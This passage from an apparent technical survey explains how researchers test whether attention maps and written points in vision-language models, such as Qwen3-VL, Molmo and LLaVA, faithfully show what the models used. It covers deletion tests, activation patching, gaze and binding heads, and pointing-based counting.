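That is a good score, but false claims are rare, so many flagged claims would be true. With an AUC of 0.83, one would expect a threshold that flags three quarters of the false claims to flag roughly one quarter of the true ones as well, which here means about 167 false claims and 946 true ones. An auditor could use these flags to decide what to check first, but not to reject answers automatically.

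Deletion gave a more surprising result:

| The model's claim | Changed after covering the map's region | Changed after covering a random region |
|---|---|---|
| The object is there, and it is | 41.0% | 1.4% |
| The object is there, but it isn't | 69.5% | 11.2% |

In *AnswerMap*'s table, covering the map's region changed 69.5% of the false claims, 58.3 points more than covering a random region. For the true claims, the gap was only 39.6 points. This doesn't quite fit the paper's conclusion that false claims don't depend on any particular part of the picture. Many of them seem to have depended on a specific part, perhaps an object that the model mistook for the one in the question. The model was also less sure of its false claims, which would explain why they changed more often whatever the researchers covered.

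The researchers also gave the model a close-up of the region the map highlighted, along with the full picture. This corrected half of the model's 42 wrong answers on 500 TextVQA questions. A close-up of a random region corrected 38%, which means much of the benefit came from having a second image. The close-up of the highlighted region also made 4% of the right answers wrong, so overall accuracy rose only from 91.6% to 92.4%.

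### Choosing heads by their effect

The poor results for attention come from maps that combine all the heads in a layer. Attention sinks dominate these maps, whose highest points hardly move when the question changes. Attention could score below chance on the agreement test because the sinks were usually outside the object.

These results don't settle whether a few well-chosen heads would do better. *AnswerMap* tried a version of the localization heads that Kang and colleagues had found, and that version performed no better than noise. But it chose the heads separately for each picture, which had also worked much less well for Kang and colleagues. The comparison was also uneven, because *AnswerMap* used 200 examples to find the best attention layer but none to find the best heads.

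An attention head that locates objects perfectly may still have little influence on the answer. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) therefore chooses heads by their influence. It starts from attention knockout, which stops a head from attending to chosen tokens and increases its remaining attention weights so that they still add up to one. If stopping a head from attending to the image lowers the model's score for a word, the head was helping to produce that word.

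Running a separate knockout for every head and every word would take too long, so they estimate the result from gradients. Let $a_j$ be the head's weight on token $j$, and $g_j$ the rate at which the word's score changes as that weight rises. Let $\bar{g}$ be the average of these rates over all tokens, weighted by attention. Blocking a set of tokens $R$ lowers the score by about

$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} a_j (g_j - \bar{g})}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} a_j}$$

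Suppose a head reads from three tokens as the model produces the word "cup". The weighted average $\bar{g}$ is 0.2 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.3.

| Token | Weight $a_j$ | Rate $g_j$ | $a_j(g_j - \bar{g})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with the cup | 0.2 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Attention sink | 0.5 | 0 | −0.65 |
| Word in the question | 0.3 | 1 | −0.09 |

Blocking the patch with the cup lowers the score by 0.74 / 0.8, or about 0.93. Blocking the sink would raise the score, because the head would then have more attention left for the cup. WISH adds up only the positive values across visual tokens, so this head gets a score of 0.93 and the sink contributes nothing, even though it receives half of the attention.

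The method ranks all heads by this score and keeps those before the point where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, it kept 71 of 1,024 heads. It then builds a map from the positive values of $g_j$ in each of these heads, smooths the maps and combines them, giving the top-ranked heads more weight.

The choice of $g_j$ removes the sinks, but it also means that a patch is bright if more attention to it would raise the word's score, even if the head barely attended to it. The map therefore isn't a direct record of what the head used and needs to be tested separately.

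Wahba and colleagues first tested the choice of heads. They had six models caption photographs, blocked the chosen heads from attending to any part of the image, and measured the effect on the words that name objects. Depending on the model, the probability of these words fell to between 41% and 81% of its original value on pictures from PASCAL VOC, and to between 17% and 59% on MS-COCO. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered the probability by at most 4%.

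WISH selects heads by estimating nearly the same effect that this comparison measures, so it was likely to win. The results for the other four selection methods are more informative. One chose the heads with the most attention on the image, and another chose those with the most compact maps. The other two used outlines drawn by people to find the heads that marked the object best. None of the four methods found heads with more than 37% of the effect of WISH's heads. Kang and colleagues combine total attention with compactness, which this experiment didn't try, so it doesn't directly test their localization heads. But it does show that a head can mark an object well without having much influence on the word for it.

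They then tested the maps by covering 0% to 90% of each picture, starting with the highest-scoring parts, and averaging how much this worsened the model's prediction. They also ran the test in reverse, restoring the highest-scoring parts of a blurred picture. Across six models, four collections of pictures and both tests, WISH did better than both TAM and DEX-AR, another recent method, in 40 of 48 comparisons. Most exceptions involved either the model GLM-4.6V or pictures from ImageNet.

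The choice of heads accounted for much of this result. On PASCAL VOC, the average damage score was 2.21 with the selected heads, 1.76 with every head that had a positive score, and 1.05 with random heads. The score for random heads is well above zero partly because covering most of a picture harms the prediction no matter where the covering starts.

The study also found that a model may use an object before naming it. In the phrase "a horse", the map for the word "a" was already high on the horse. Covering that region lowered the probability of "horse" more than covering the regions marked for other small words in the caption. An auditor who blocks attention only at the word "horse" may therefore miss what the model read one word earlier. This could be one reason blocking the most influential heads often left the word fairly likely.

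### Tests that disagree

Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, argue that the usual deletion tests fail for vision-language models because the text often reveals the answer. For example, a model asked "Is there a tennis racket?" can guess "yes" from the words, so covering the racket barely changes its confidence, and even a box drawn by a person gets a bad score.

They propose removing image regions and words together. If $f$ is the model's confidence in its answer, the synergy between the marked region and the marked words is

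$$f(\text{both removed}) - f(\text{region removed}) - f(\text{words removed}) + f(\text{nothing removed})$$

The measure averages this over masks of increasing size. It also includes a reversed version, which starts with everything hidden and reveals the marked parts. Here are two invented cases:

| | Nothing removed | Region removed | Words removed | Both removed | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
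| The model needs both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

The measure rewards pointers to evidence that the model combines with the question. It doesn't solve the problem of the second copy, because in the second row a pointer to the right region would get a negative score. Ky and colleagues reduce this problem by using questions meant to be hard to answer from text alone.

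Ky and colleagues compared eight explanation methods on three small models. Random maps scored 0.073 on average. AttnLRP, which extends to attention the backward calculation that produced the horse heatmaps, scored highest at 0.102, followed by attention rollout at 0.101. TAM and LLaVA-CAM, which are designed for vision-language models, both scored 0.081. The differences are statistically significant but small, and scores varied far more between individual questions. Ky and colleagues suspect that the newer methods work too much like object detectors, marking what a person would expect to see.

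This ranking conflicts with the deletion results on TextVQA, where attention rollout was barely better than random and TAM had a gap of 25 points. The experiments used different models and questions, and the synergy measure also depends on how well a method picks out the important words, so each ranking could be right for its own setting. Wahba and colleagues found yet another order on ordinary questions about photographs, where covering the regions marked by Qwen3-VL-8B's plain attention did more damage than covering those marked by TAM. An auditor can't assume that a method that did well in one of these studies will do well on another model.

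Results can also vary between images for the same model. *AnswerMap* reports that Song, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that the faithfulness of attention depends on the input, and that often no single attended region is necessary. The model may have ignored those regions, or several of them may have contained the same evidence. An auditor could distinguish these cases by covering all the regions together.

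## Attention heads that find, carry and follow a location

Covering part of an image can show that a model's answer depended on that part, but not how the information reached the answer. To trace that path, researchers alter the model's internal computations while it runs. Their experiments suggest that a vision-language model first identifies the region a question refers to, then passes that location to the position where it generates the answer, and then retrieves information from the region. Attention maps mostly show this last step.

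### Copying and blocking

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, traced these steps in Qwen3-VL-8B. They used strips of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" The prompt ended with "Answer:", so the model produced its letter directly after the colon. Here are two invented strips of this kind:

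| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | Panel 4 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | circle, E | square, F | heart, G | star, H | heart | G |
| Target | star, A | heart, B | circle, C | square, D | star | A |

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run into another:

1. Run the model on the source strip and store an activation, such as the output of one attention head at one token.
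2. Run the model on the target strip, but replace the same activation with the stored one.
3. Check which letter the model gives.

The letter indicates what the copied activation contained.

| Answer after the patch | What the activation carried |
|---|---|
| A | Nothing that affects the answer |
| B | The request for a heart |
| C | The location of the source's answer, panel 3 |
| D | The source's layout, in which the star is in panel 4 |
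| G | The source's finished answer |

C is the most informative result. The target's panel 3 contains a circle, which neither question mentions, so the model should answer C only if the patch gave it the location "panel 3".

Patching gives stronger evidence than probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) explains that a probe shows only that the information is present, while patching shows whether it influences the output.

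Attention knockout instead removes a connection. In the target run, a researcher could block a group of heads from attending to panel 1 and see whether the model still answers A. This tests whether the answer depends on that connection, whereas patching tests whether an activation is enough to change the answer. The results can differ when several heads do the same job, because blocking some of them leaves others that can still carry the information.

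### Heads that follow a description

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, searched Qwen3-VL-8B for heads whose attention moves to whichever part of a picture the model is describing. They joined six comic panels into a strip and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head, they measured the attention from the last token of the prompt to each panel and averaged it over 500 strips. If $A_{k,k}$ is the total weight on panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, the head's gaze score is

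$$\frac{1}{6} \sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k}$$

A head that always puts 40% of its attention on the right panel scores 0.4, while one that puts 1% there and the rest on text scores 0.01, even though all its attention to the image is on that panel. A head that always attends to panel 1 scores at most one sixth.

Gandikota and Bau called the 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, gaze heads. When the model described a whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel along with the text. It moved from right to left when the researchers asked for the panels in reverse order.

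To test whether this attention affects the answer, they asked the model about the main event in the strip while forcing the gaze heads to attend to one panel. They added a large number to the heads' attention scores for that panel and subtracted it from the scores for the other panels. Another language model then judged which panel the answer described.

| Heads forced onto the chosen panel | Answers that described it |
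|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads that attend most to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 localization heads | 60.2% |
| 100 random heads from similar layers | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |
| Chance | 16.7% |

Redirecting every head made the model produce nonsense. The localization heads, which Kang and colleagues had used to draw boxes, steered answers less well than the gaze heads. The two lists had only one of their top ten heads in common.

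The result for random heads depends on how researchers sample them. When Gandikota and Bau drew them from the lower half of the gaze ranking instead, 38.6% of answers described the chosen panel, which is less than half the rate for gaze heads but well above chance.

Redirecting the same heads also worked on photographs. Gandikota and Bau redirected them to one labelled object and asked the model for the main object in "this part of the image". The model named the chosen object in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% when random heads were redirected. The rate was 80.3% for large objects and 61.7% for small ones.

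Some models don't seem to have comparable heads. The best rate on comics was between 62% and 69% for Ovis1.5, Qwen2-VL and InternVL3.5, but only 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B and 8.3% for Bunny-3B. The developers of the three weaker models connected a ready-made vision encoder to the language model without training the encoder further. Gandikota and Bau suggest that this may prevent gaze heads from forming, but note that the models also differ in other ways, including image resolution. LLaVA-1.5 does have heads that locate objects accurately, so good localization doesn't guarantee that someone can steer a model's answers through its attention.

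### From the word "star" to the letter

Gaze heads attend to the correct panel, but they must first receive its location. Gandikota and colleagues searched for the heads that supply it. They patched one head at a time on 200 pairs of strips, ranked the heads by their effect, and used another 100 pairs to choose how many to keep. They then measured the results on 500 new pairs.

| Heads | Where they act | What the researchers copied | Answers that moved to the source's location | Same number of random heads |
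|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 binding heads | At the word "star" | Outputs | 85.9% | At most 0.1% |
| 16 relay heads | At the colon | Values read from earlier words | 87.5% | At most 0.1% |
| 32 gaze heads | At the colon | Queries | 74.0% | 0.0% |

**Binding heads** match the request to the picture. They act while the model processes the word "star", before it reaches the colon. To learn how they do this, the researchers separately patched parts of these heads and a few closely related ones. Copying the queries, which determine what a head searches for, produced B in 81.0% of cases, because the model now searched its own strip for a heart. Replacing the image tokens' keys, which determine where a head finds a match, produced D in 83.1%. Changing both produced C in 95.0%.

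Changing the values of the image tokens had almost no effect. When the binding heads read the source's values instead, the model still answered A in 95.4% of cases. These heads therefore pass on the answer's location rather than its letter.

**Relay heads** carry this location to the colon. When the researchers blocked them from attending to the text, the model kept its correct answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% for random heads. In another test, they patched the binding heads but made the relay heads read the target's original values. The model returned to its original answer in 99.8% of cases, so the patched location had reached the answer through the relay heads.

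**Gaze heads** use the location to read the letter. When they read the source's image-token values at the target's location, the model gave the source's letter from that panel in 93.7% of cases. In the example, that letter would be E, from panel 1.

The same order appears at the colon, which holds the location before it holds the letter. Researchers tested this by copying everything the model had computed there after a given layer from a source run into another run. Up to layer 20 of 36, this almost never changes the answer. At layer 24, it moves the answer to the source's location in 78.6% of cases, and from layer 30 on, it changes the answer to the source's letter in at least 95%.

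Binding heads also help the model keep its place in a list. If a question asks for the letter inside every star, the model has to track which panels it has already covered. After it writes a letter, the binding heads link that letter to its panel. When the researchers made these heads read a strip in which the last letter was one panel further to the right, the model continued from the new position and skipped a panel in 84.2% of cases, which never happened with random heads.

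### What a gaze map leaves out

Gandikota and Bau chose their 100 gaze heads by attention alone. Gandikota and colleagues later checked how many of the heads they had found by patching were on that published list.

| Heads found by patching | On the published list | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaze heads | 23 of 32 | 2.8 |
| Binding heads and two related heads | 3 of 18 | 1.6 |
| Relay heads | 4 of 16 | 1.4 |

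The published list contains most of the heads that read the region but few of those that found it or carried its location. This is the study's most important result for an audit, because an attention map made from the listed heads can show which region the model read but not why it chose that region.

A medical model might locate a lesion in a photograph of skin partly by using a ruler that a doctor placed beside it. Its gaze heads would then attend to the lesion. The attention map would look right, and a reviewer would see no sign that the ruler had influenced the choice of location.

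A map of the reading step can also look right when the answer is wrong. In an early check with all 26 letters, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 98.0% of questions correctly. Most of its errors were letters that appeared nowhere in the strip, such as O instead of Q. In 97.6% of those errors, the published gaze heads attended most to the correct panel, so the model had found the right place but misread the letter.

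Other errors come from choosing the wrong place. Gandikota and colleagues gave the model longer strips of ten panels, seven of which matched the question, and it sometimes left a matching panel out of its list. In 68.3% of these cases, the gaze heads attended most to the panel the model named instead. The binding heads had correctly linked the previous letter to its panel every time. A reviewer who saw only the gaze map would find it consistent with the answer and might not notice the omission.

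The researchers couldn't find a small group of heads that chooses the next panel. The choice seems to involve many heads in layers 20 to 25, so no single attention map shows it.

Some influential heads hardly attend to the image. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) reports that patching one head in InternVL3 changed 13 of 50 answers. That head put 96.0% of its attention on its own position in the text and 0.3% on visual tokens. Its image heatmap would be almost blank, but an audit that left out the head would miss part of how the model reached its answer.

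### Naming an object and drawing its box

To write a box around an object, a model has to find the object and determine its edges. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* examined this by rearranging visual tokens before they entered the language model. Copying random tokens from an object into a ring around it made the predicted box grow to include the ring, even though the added tokens were out of place, with an eye possibly below a mouth. This suggests that the model draws its box around the area covered by the object's tokens, even if the object's parts are not in their usual arrangement.

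Shuffling the tokens inside the object supports this conclusion for two of the three models:

| | LLaVA-1.5-7B | LLaVA-1.5-13B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization score, original order | 35.3 | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| Tokens shuffled within the object | 35.3 | 45.2 | 37.7 |
| All image tokens shuffled | 1.9 | 0.3 | 4.7 |

InternVL lost almost half of its score, so the arrangement inside an object seems to matter for that model. But shuffling within the object barely affected any model's ability to name the object.

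As with SAM's outlines, a box around a whole horse therefore doesn't show which part of the animal the model used.

The researchers then looked for the heads responsible, using 50 pairs of photographs. Each pair consisted of an original and a copy from which an image generator had removed the object. They patched one head at a time from the original into the run on the edited copy. To measure the effect, they used perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. A head's mediation fraction is

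$$\text{MF} = \frac{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{patched}}}{P_{\text{removed}} - P_{\text{original}}}$$

where each $P$ is the perplexity of the correct answer in that run. If the perplexity is 9 without the object, 3 with it and 6 after the patch, the fraction is 0.5, so the head has restored half of the difference.

Only a few heads had large fractions, and the heads most important for naming an object mostly differed from those most important for locating it. The two top-ten lists shared two heads in the LLaVA models and one in InternVL. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) found a similar separation between locating objects and judging their relative positions, with two or three heads shared between the top-ten lists.

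The two tasks are still connected, because switching off the heads that matter most for naming also made the models much worse at locating objects. This suggests that a model first identifies an object and then works out its extent. The experiment measured only localization, so it doesn't show whether naming depends on the heads that matter most for locating. An auditor who asks a model for an answer and then for a box may be testing largely different parts of the model.

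### Which token to read from

*Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* also searched for heads that models need to write boxes. It scored each head by how much attention the head put on the correct object while the model produced its answer. The study calls the 20 highest-scoring heads, about one in fifty, visual retrieval heads.

Blocking these 20 heads lowered localization accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, while blocking 20 random heads had little effect. The models still wrote boxes in the correct format, but in the wrong places. The pattern held for eleven models on collections of real photographs. The same heads also mattered for questions about counting, attributes and spatial relations. Five to ten examples were enough to find nearly the same heads as 200 examples.

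The study compared several scoring rules and found that the choice of token mattered most. Heads that attended to the object while the model wrote its answer had a larger effect than those that attended to it while the model processed the question. Blocking visual retrieval heads also did more damage than blocking localization heads, which Kang and colleagues had selected using attention from the end of the question.

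Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, confirmed on Qwen3-VL-8B that the choice of token matters, but reached a different conclusion about which token is best. Changing the token typically replaced about half of the top 100 heads, whereas the lists from two random halves of the same data shared at least 96 heads.

Kadir and Sonntag then blocked each set of heads from attending to the image and asked the model what a photograph showed, giving it four possible answers. Blocking the heads found in photographs from the words of a question, such as "Find the truck", lowered the probability of the correct answer by about 13 points. Blocking the heads found from the model's written answer lowered it by only about one point. These results may conflict with *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* because that earlier study mainly tested boxes, while Kadir and Sonntag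 tested naming. Either way, an auditor can't assume that one list of "visual heads" covers every kind of question.

### From steered answers to ordinary ones

Steering shows that a group of heads can change an answer, but not that their attention records everything that influenced an ordinary answer. Gandikota and Bau's intervention pushed 100 heads toward one panel so strongly that it left almost no attention for anything else, a state a model may never enter by itself.

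If a model recognises horses by the source tag on their photos, an auditor might still get it to say "dog" by redirecting its gaze heads to a dog in the background. The original answer, "horse", could have come from the tag through other heads.

Blocking attention shows that such other routes exist. When Gandikota and colleagues stopped their 32 gaze heads from attending to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B still gave the correct letter in 88.2% of cases. Information about the letter had already reached the tokens between the word "star" and the colon, and the model could retrieve it from them at the colon. When those tokens were also blocked from attending to the image, only 2.6% of answers remained correct. A map taken at the colon can therefore mark the correct panel even when the model could have answered without attending to that panel from the colon.

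Kadir and Sonntag also question the steering evidence. They arranged four photographs in a square and compared steering heads towards the correct photograph with steering them towards a wrong one. None of their twelve sets of heads, including some chosen by the gaze-head method, did significantly better than random sets from the same layers. The random sets scored from −0.34 to 0.84, where 0 means no useful steering and 1 is the maximum. They point out that the original study had compared its gaze heads with only one random set.

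This makes one failed random set weak evidence that the discovered heads are special. It doesn't overturn the result on comics, because in that test the model described a panel in its own words, while Kadir and Sonntag measured its choice between four letters. The patching results have better controls. Gandikota and colleagues drew new random heads for every pair of strips, and patching those heads' queries or image values moved at most 2.1% of answers, however many heads they used.

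Most of the patching evidence comes from artificial images, though. The binding, relay and gaze heads kept their roles when the researchers scattered shapes on a blank background or drew them over photographs, but the task was still to find a letter in a shape. For ordinary photographs, the researchers asked the model questions such as "What animals are in this image?" In 83.6% of the lists it gave, the gaze heads attended more to the animal or object it was about to name than to the one it had just named. This fits the same account but is only a correlation.

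In another intervention on these lists, the researchers blocked the comma after the first item from attending to that item's name, and the model named that item again in 79.6% of cases. This supports the finding that a model uses its earlier words to keep its place, but it doesn't test how the model chose each region.

The panels also made the artificial images unusually easy to study, because they kept each shape's information in separate visual tokens. When the shapes were on a blank background instead, the researchers blocked all the text after the image from attending to the area around a shape, and the model still named its letter every time. It did so in 84.2% of cases even when they blocked every token closer to that shape than to any other. On photographs, blocking attention to an object's region left 70% of lists unchanged.

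Gandikota and colleagues attribute this to mixing between patches in the vision encoder. Information could also pass between image tokens inside the language model, because the researchers blocked only the text. This may be why overwriting an object's tokens before they entered the language model did much more damage in *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*. Either way, a head can get information about an object while attending elsewhere.

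The route also depends on the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that information about spatial relations passed through the words of the question before it reached the answer, while information for recognising an object did not. Heads that carry a location in the letter task may therefore matter little when someone asks what a picture shows.

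Even within the Qwen3-VL family, the heads differ in importance. Blocking the relay heads left only 3.0% of answers correct in the 2B model but had no effect in the 32B model. In Gemma 3 and Idefics3, copying everything computed at the colon moved the answer to the source's location in only 30.5% and 38.5% of cases at the best layer, compared with 25% by guessing. An auditor would have to repeat the search for each model. Applying the 8B model's published list of gaze heads to the 2B model moved just 10.0% of answers.

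## What training a model to point changes inside it

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model with the binding, relay and gaze heads, was trained on boxes and points. That training may have created those heads, or only strengthened heads that would have formed anyway. Molmo, a family of open vision-language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good place to start on this question because its developers published their data and measured what the pointing data contributed.

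To collect the pointing data for *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024), annotators chose something in a picture, described it and then pointed to every instance of it. The data also includes requests to point to things that aren't in the picture. It contains 2.3 million pairs of questions and points, on 223,000 pictures.

Molmo writes its points as ordinary text, with both coordinates running from 0 to 100. It numbers them and lists them from top to bottom and left to right. If the question asks how many objects there are, the total comes after the last point. Training uses the same loss as for any other text:

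$$L = -\sum_t \log P(w_t \mid \text{image}, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

where $w_t$ is the correct token at step $t$. Nothing in this loss refers to attention. A wrong digit raises it, but a head that attends to the wrong object doesn't, as long as the digits come out right.

Deitke and colleagues fine-tuned several versions of the model only on pointing and counting data and compared them on photographs with 2 to 10 objects.

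| What the model learned to write | Correct counts |
|---|---|
| Count only | 80.2% |
| Points, then count | 86.3% |
| Count, then points | 77.6% |
| Points in no fixed order, then count | 74.1% |
| Random points (right number of them), then count | 76.3% |

The random points rule out the simple explanation that pointing helps because it gives the model more tokens in which to compute. Pointing helps only when the locations are right. The order matters too, because points that come after the count can't have influenced it. Auditors therefore have more reason to distrust points that follow an answer than points that precede it.

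### Search heads

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, examined whether Molmo-7B attends to each object while it writes that object's coordinates. They asked the model to count things in photographs by pointing, and compared its attention with its text in every layer:

1. Record the attention to the picture for each token of a written point.
2. Set every weight to zero unless it is above 90% of the map's highest weight.
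3. Calculate the centre of what remains, as the average position weighted by attention.
4. Average the centres over the tokens of the point, and measure the distance to the written coordinates.

The distance was smallest at layer 19 of 28. The second step makes this result look somewhat better than it is, because it removes everything except the peak. A layer that spread most of its attention thinly over the rest of the picture would still have a centre on the object.

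A match of this kind is only a correlation, so Haputhanthri and colleagues also intervened, with a form of activation patching. They took two points from one list, A and B, and made a layer use B's attention map while the model was writing point A. Let $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ be the model's scores for the two sets of coordinates in the ordinary run, and $f^*(A)$ and $f^*(B)$ the scores after the replacement. The effect is

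$$s = [f^*(B) - f^*(A)] + [f(A) - f(B)]$$

If the scores for A and B are 5 and 1 before the replacement and 2 and 6 after it, the effect is 4 + 4 = 8. If the replacement changes nothing, the effect is 0.

The effect also peaked at layer 19. The researchers replaced the attention maps of one head at a time and found a set of heads in that layer that had a significant influence on the coordinates. They call these search heads. So although training never rewarded the model for attending to the right object, the attention in this layer helps determine which coordinates it writes.

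Three kinds of replacement also show how the model tracks its place. The table applies the reported pattern to an invented picture of ten objects, numbered in reading order. A is object 3 and B is object 6.

| Replacement | Objects the model points to |
|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| B's map at the third point | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
| A's map at the sixth point | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 |
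| Both | 1, 2, 6, 7, 8, 3, then on from 8 |

If the model relied only on its last point, it would go from object 3 to object 4 in the bottom two rows. Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that it keeps a record of the objects it has already counted. The record seems limited, though, because a full list would send the model back for objects 3, 4 and 5 in the second row. The simplest rule that fits all the rows is that the model continues from the farthest object it has reached. Molmo's training probably encourages this, because the points in it are always in reading order. The replacements don't show whether the record is in the model's activations or whether the model rereads the coordinates it has written.

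One wrong jump can therefore make the model skip several objects. A reviewer could see this as a gap in the written points, but couldn't detect it from a count alone.

For the ablation test, the researchers switched to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They identified search heads in that model from 37 replacements on 13 pictures, then stopped the highest-ranked ones from attending to the image. Accuracy on 100 examples fell substantially even when they blocked only a few of these heads, while blocking random or low-ranked heads made little difference. The experiments on Molmo show that changing the attention can move a point, but not that Molmo depends on these particular heads.

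### Teaching other models to point

Haputhanthri and colleagues explain why pointing helps in terms of binding errors, in which a model combines features of different objects, for example by reporting a blue circle in a picture of a blue square and a red circle. They found a likely cause of these errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The model's internal representations of two objects were partly similar whenever the objects shared a colour or a shape, and when it searched for a target among other objects, its attention went mainly to those that shared a feature with the target.

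They then fine-tuned two versions of this model, along with two each of Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. One version learned to answer directly, while the other learned to write each object's coordinates, colour and shape before it answered.

In the search task, every training picture with a target contained exactly one, among 49 other objects. Both versions of Qwen2.5-VL became almost perfect at this. When the researchers added more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that points stayed accurate. The direct version had apparently learned some statistical regularity of the training pictures instead of learning to search. Like the source tag, this is a shortcut that the ordinary test score did not reveal.

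Counting gave a similar result. After training on pictures with up to 10 objects, the models had to count 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy dropped to 0% for larger counts, while the version that points did well, even when the test pictures were more or less varied than those in training. On real photographs, pointing also helped with larger counts, but both versions struggled even with the numbers they had trained on. The evidence for the claim that pointing eliminates binding errors therefore comes from simple artificial pictures.

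The coordinates themselves seem to matter. Versions of the model that wrote dots instead of coordinates did worse, as did versions that described each object before locating it. Training with the points in shuffled order gave somewhat lower accuracy than the standard order, but it made the model robust to having its attention maps replaced.

After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL also attended less to the distracting objects, and its attention was centred closer to the objects it was writing about. The original model already attended to objects one at a time when given the same instructions, but less precisely. This comparison includes only the cases in which the original model named the right objects, because it was very bad at counting this way.

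### Whether the count comes from the points

*Getting to the Point* (Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning four models on pictures of one to nine identical shapes in a nine-by-nine grid. Each model learned either to give the count immediately or to write the points first, from the same pictures and questions. The table shows the results for 10 to 18 shapes, as percentages of test pictures.

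| | InternVL3.5 | LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct count is right | 45.4 | 31.1 | 31.9 | 31.7 |
| Count written after the points is right | 97.3 | 72.4 | 46.5 | 19.5 |
| Number of points is right | 98.1 | 92.1 | 94.8 | 81.7 |
| Every point is right | 98.1 | 80.9 | 88.1 | 76.1 |
| Written count equals number of points | 99.3 | 77.7 | 48.8 | 20.6 |

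Three of the four models counted more accurately when they pointed first than when they counted directly. The exception, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, usually wrote good points and then a number that didn't match them. For all four models, counting the points gave a more accurate answer than the number the model wrote.

Pointing first and counting directly were both nearly perfect in most models when pictures showed familiar numbers of shapes. On real photographs with familiar numbers of objects, pointing first gave the right number for 76% to 82% of pictures, compared with 69% to 75% for direct counting. With 11 to 20 real objects, even counting the points gave the right number for only 16% to 34% of pictures.

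Models usually counted less accurately when asked to point without first being trained for the task. InternVL3.5's accuracy on the larger counts fell from 46.8% to 24.4%. Molmo-7B, which had already been trained to point, improved from 53.1% to 99.95% on pictures with one to nine shapes.

The points were good but imperfect explanations. Their F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented points, was between 94.5% and 99.9% on the larger counts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B wrote the right number of points for 94.8% of pictures but got every point right for only 88.1%, so in about 7% of pictures the number was correct but at least one point was misplaced. Three of the models also pointed more accurately in the left part of the picture than in the right, which a reviewer couldn't tell from an overall score.

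Alghisi and colleagues then tested what the count depended on, using pictures with familiar numbers of shapes:

- They gave the models the correct list of points but replaced the picture with a black one. Accuracy fell by at most 1.2 percentage points.
- They removed one point from the list. Accuracy fell by 82 to 94 points, because the models didn't recover the missing object.

This is a deletion test on the text instead of the image, and the points pass it. The points must in turn depend on the image, because general knowledge couldn't supply the positions of randomly placed shapes. So the written points faithfully record how the models reached their count, at least for familiar numbers. For larger numbers, the written count often disagreed with the points, so something else must have influenced it.

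In another test, they trained the models to write "X" instead of each pair of coordinates. Accuracy stayed above 97% for familiar counts but fell by at least 60 points for larger ones. They also used activation patching to swap the visual tokens of two pictures at different layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the swap stopped affecting the count at around layers 18 to 22. This cutoff came later for larger numbers in the version that counts directly, but stayed about the same in the version that points.

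These were fairly small models with special training. In *Give the Model a Finger*, Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models without fine-tuning, including several closed ones. The models could place numbered tags on a picture and look at the result. After the first round of tags, the researchers secretly deleted a correct one. Gemini 3.7 Flash tagged the object again in 84% of runs, and its final answer equalled the number of visible tags in 84%. GPT-5 mini replaced the missing tag in only 33%. Its tags were also much less accurate, and in ordinary runs its answer matched the number of tags only 65% of the time.

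Gemini 3.7 Flash evidently used the picture again, whereas the models that Alghisi and colleagues tested relied on the list. Jia and colleagues told the models to check for untagged objects, which may explain the difference. The tags rarely improved accuracy, but they let the researchers see which objects a model had missed or counted twice. The test also gives auditors an easy way to check whether a model's answer follows its marks, without access to its weights.

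### Location data in the training mix

LLaVA-1.5 was trained with some grounding supervision, although Cao and colleagues described the grounding they read from its attention as emerging without any. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, report that they added RefCOCO and Visual Genome, another collection that links phrases to regions of photographs, to improve the model's ability to locate fine details. *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning* (2025) lists both as the visual grounding part of the training mix. A text-only version of GPT-4 also used object boxes, together with captions, to write conversations about pictures for the original LLaVA's instruction data.

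Kang and colleagues used phrases from RefCOCO, a collection LLaVA had already trained on, to find the model's localization heads.

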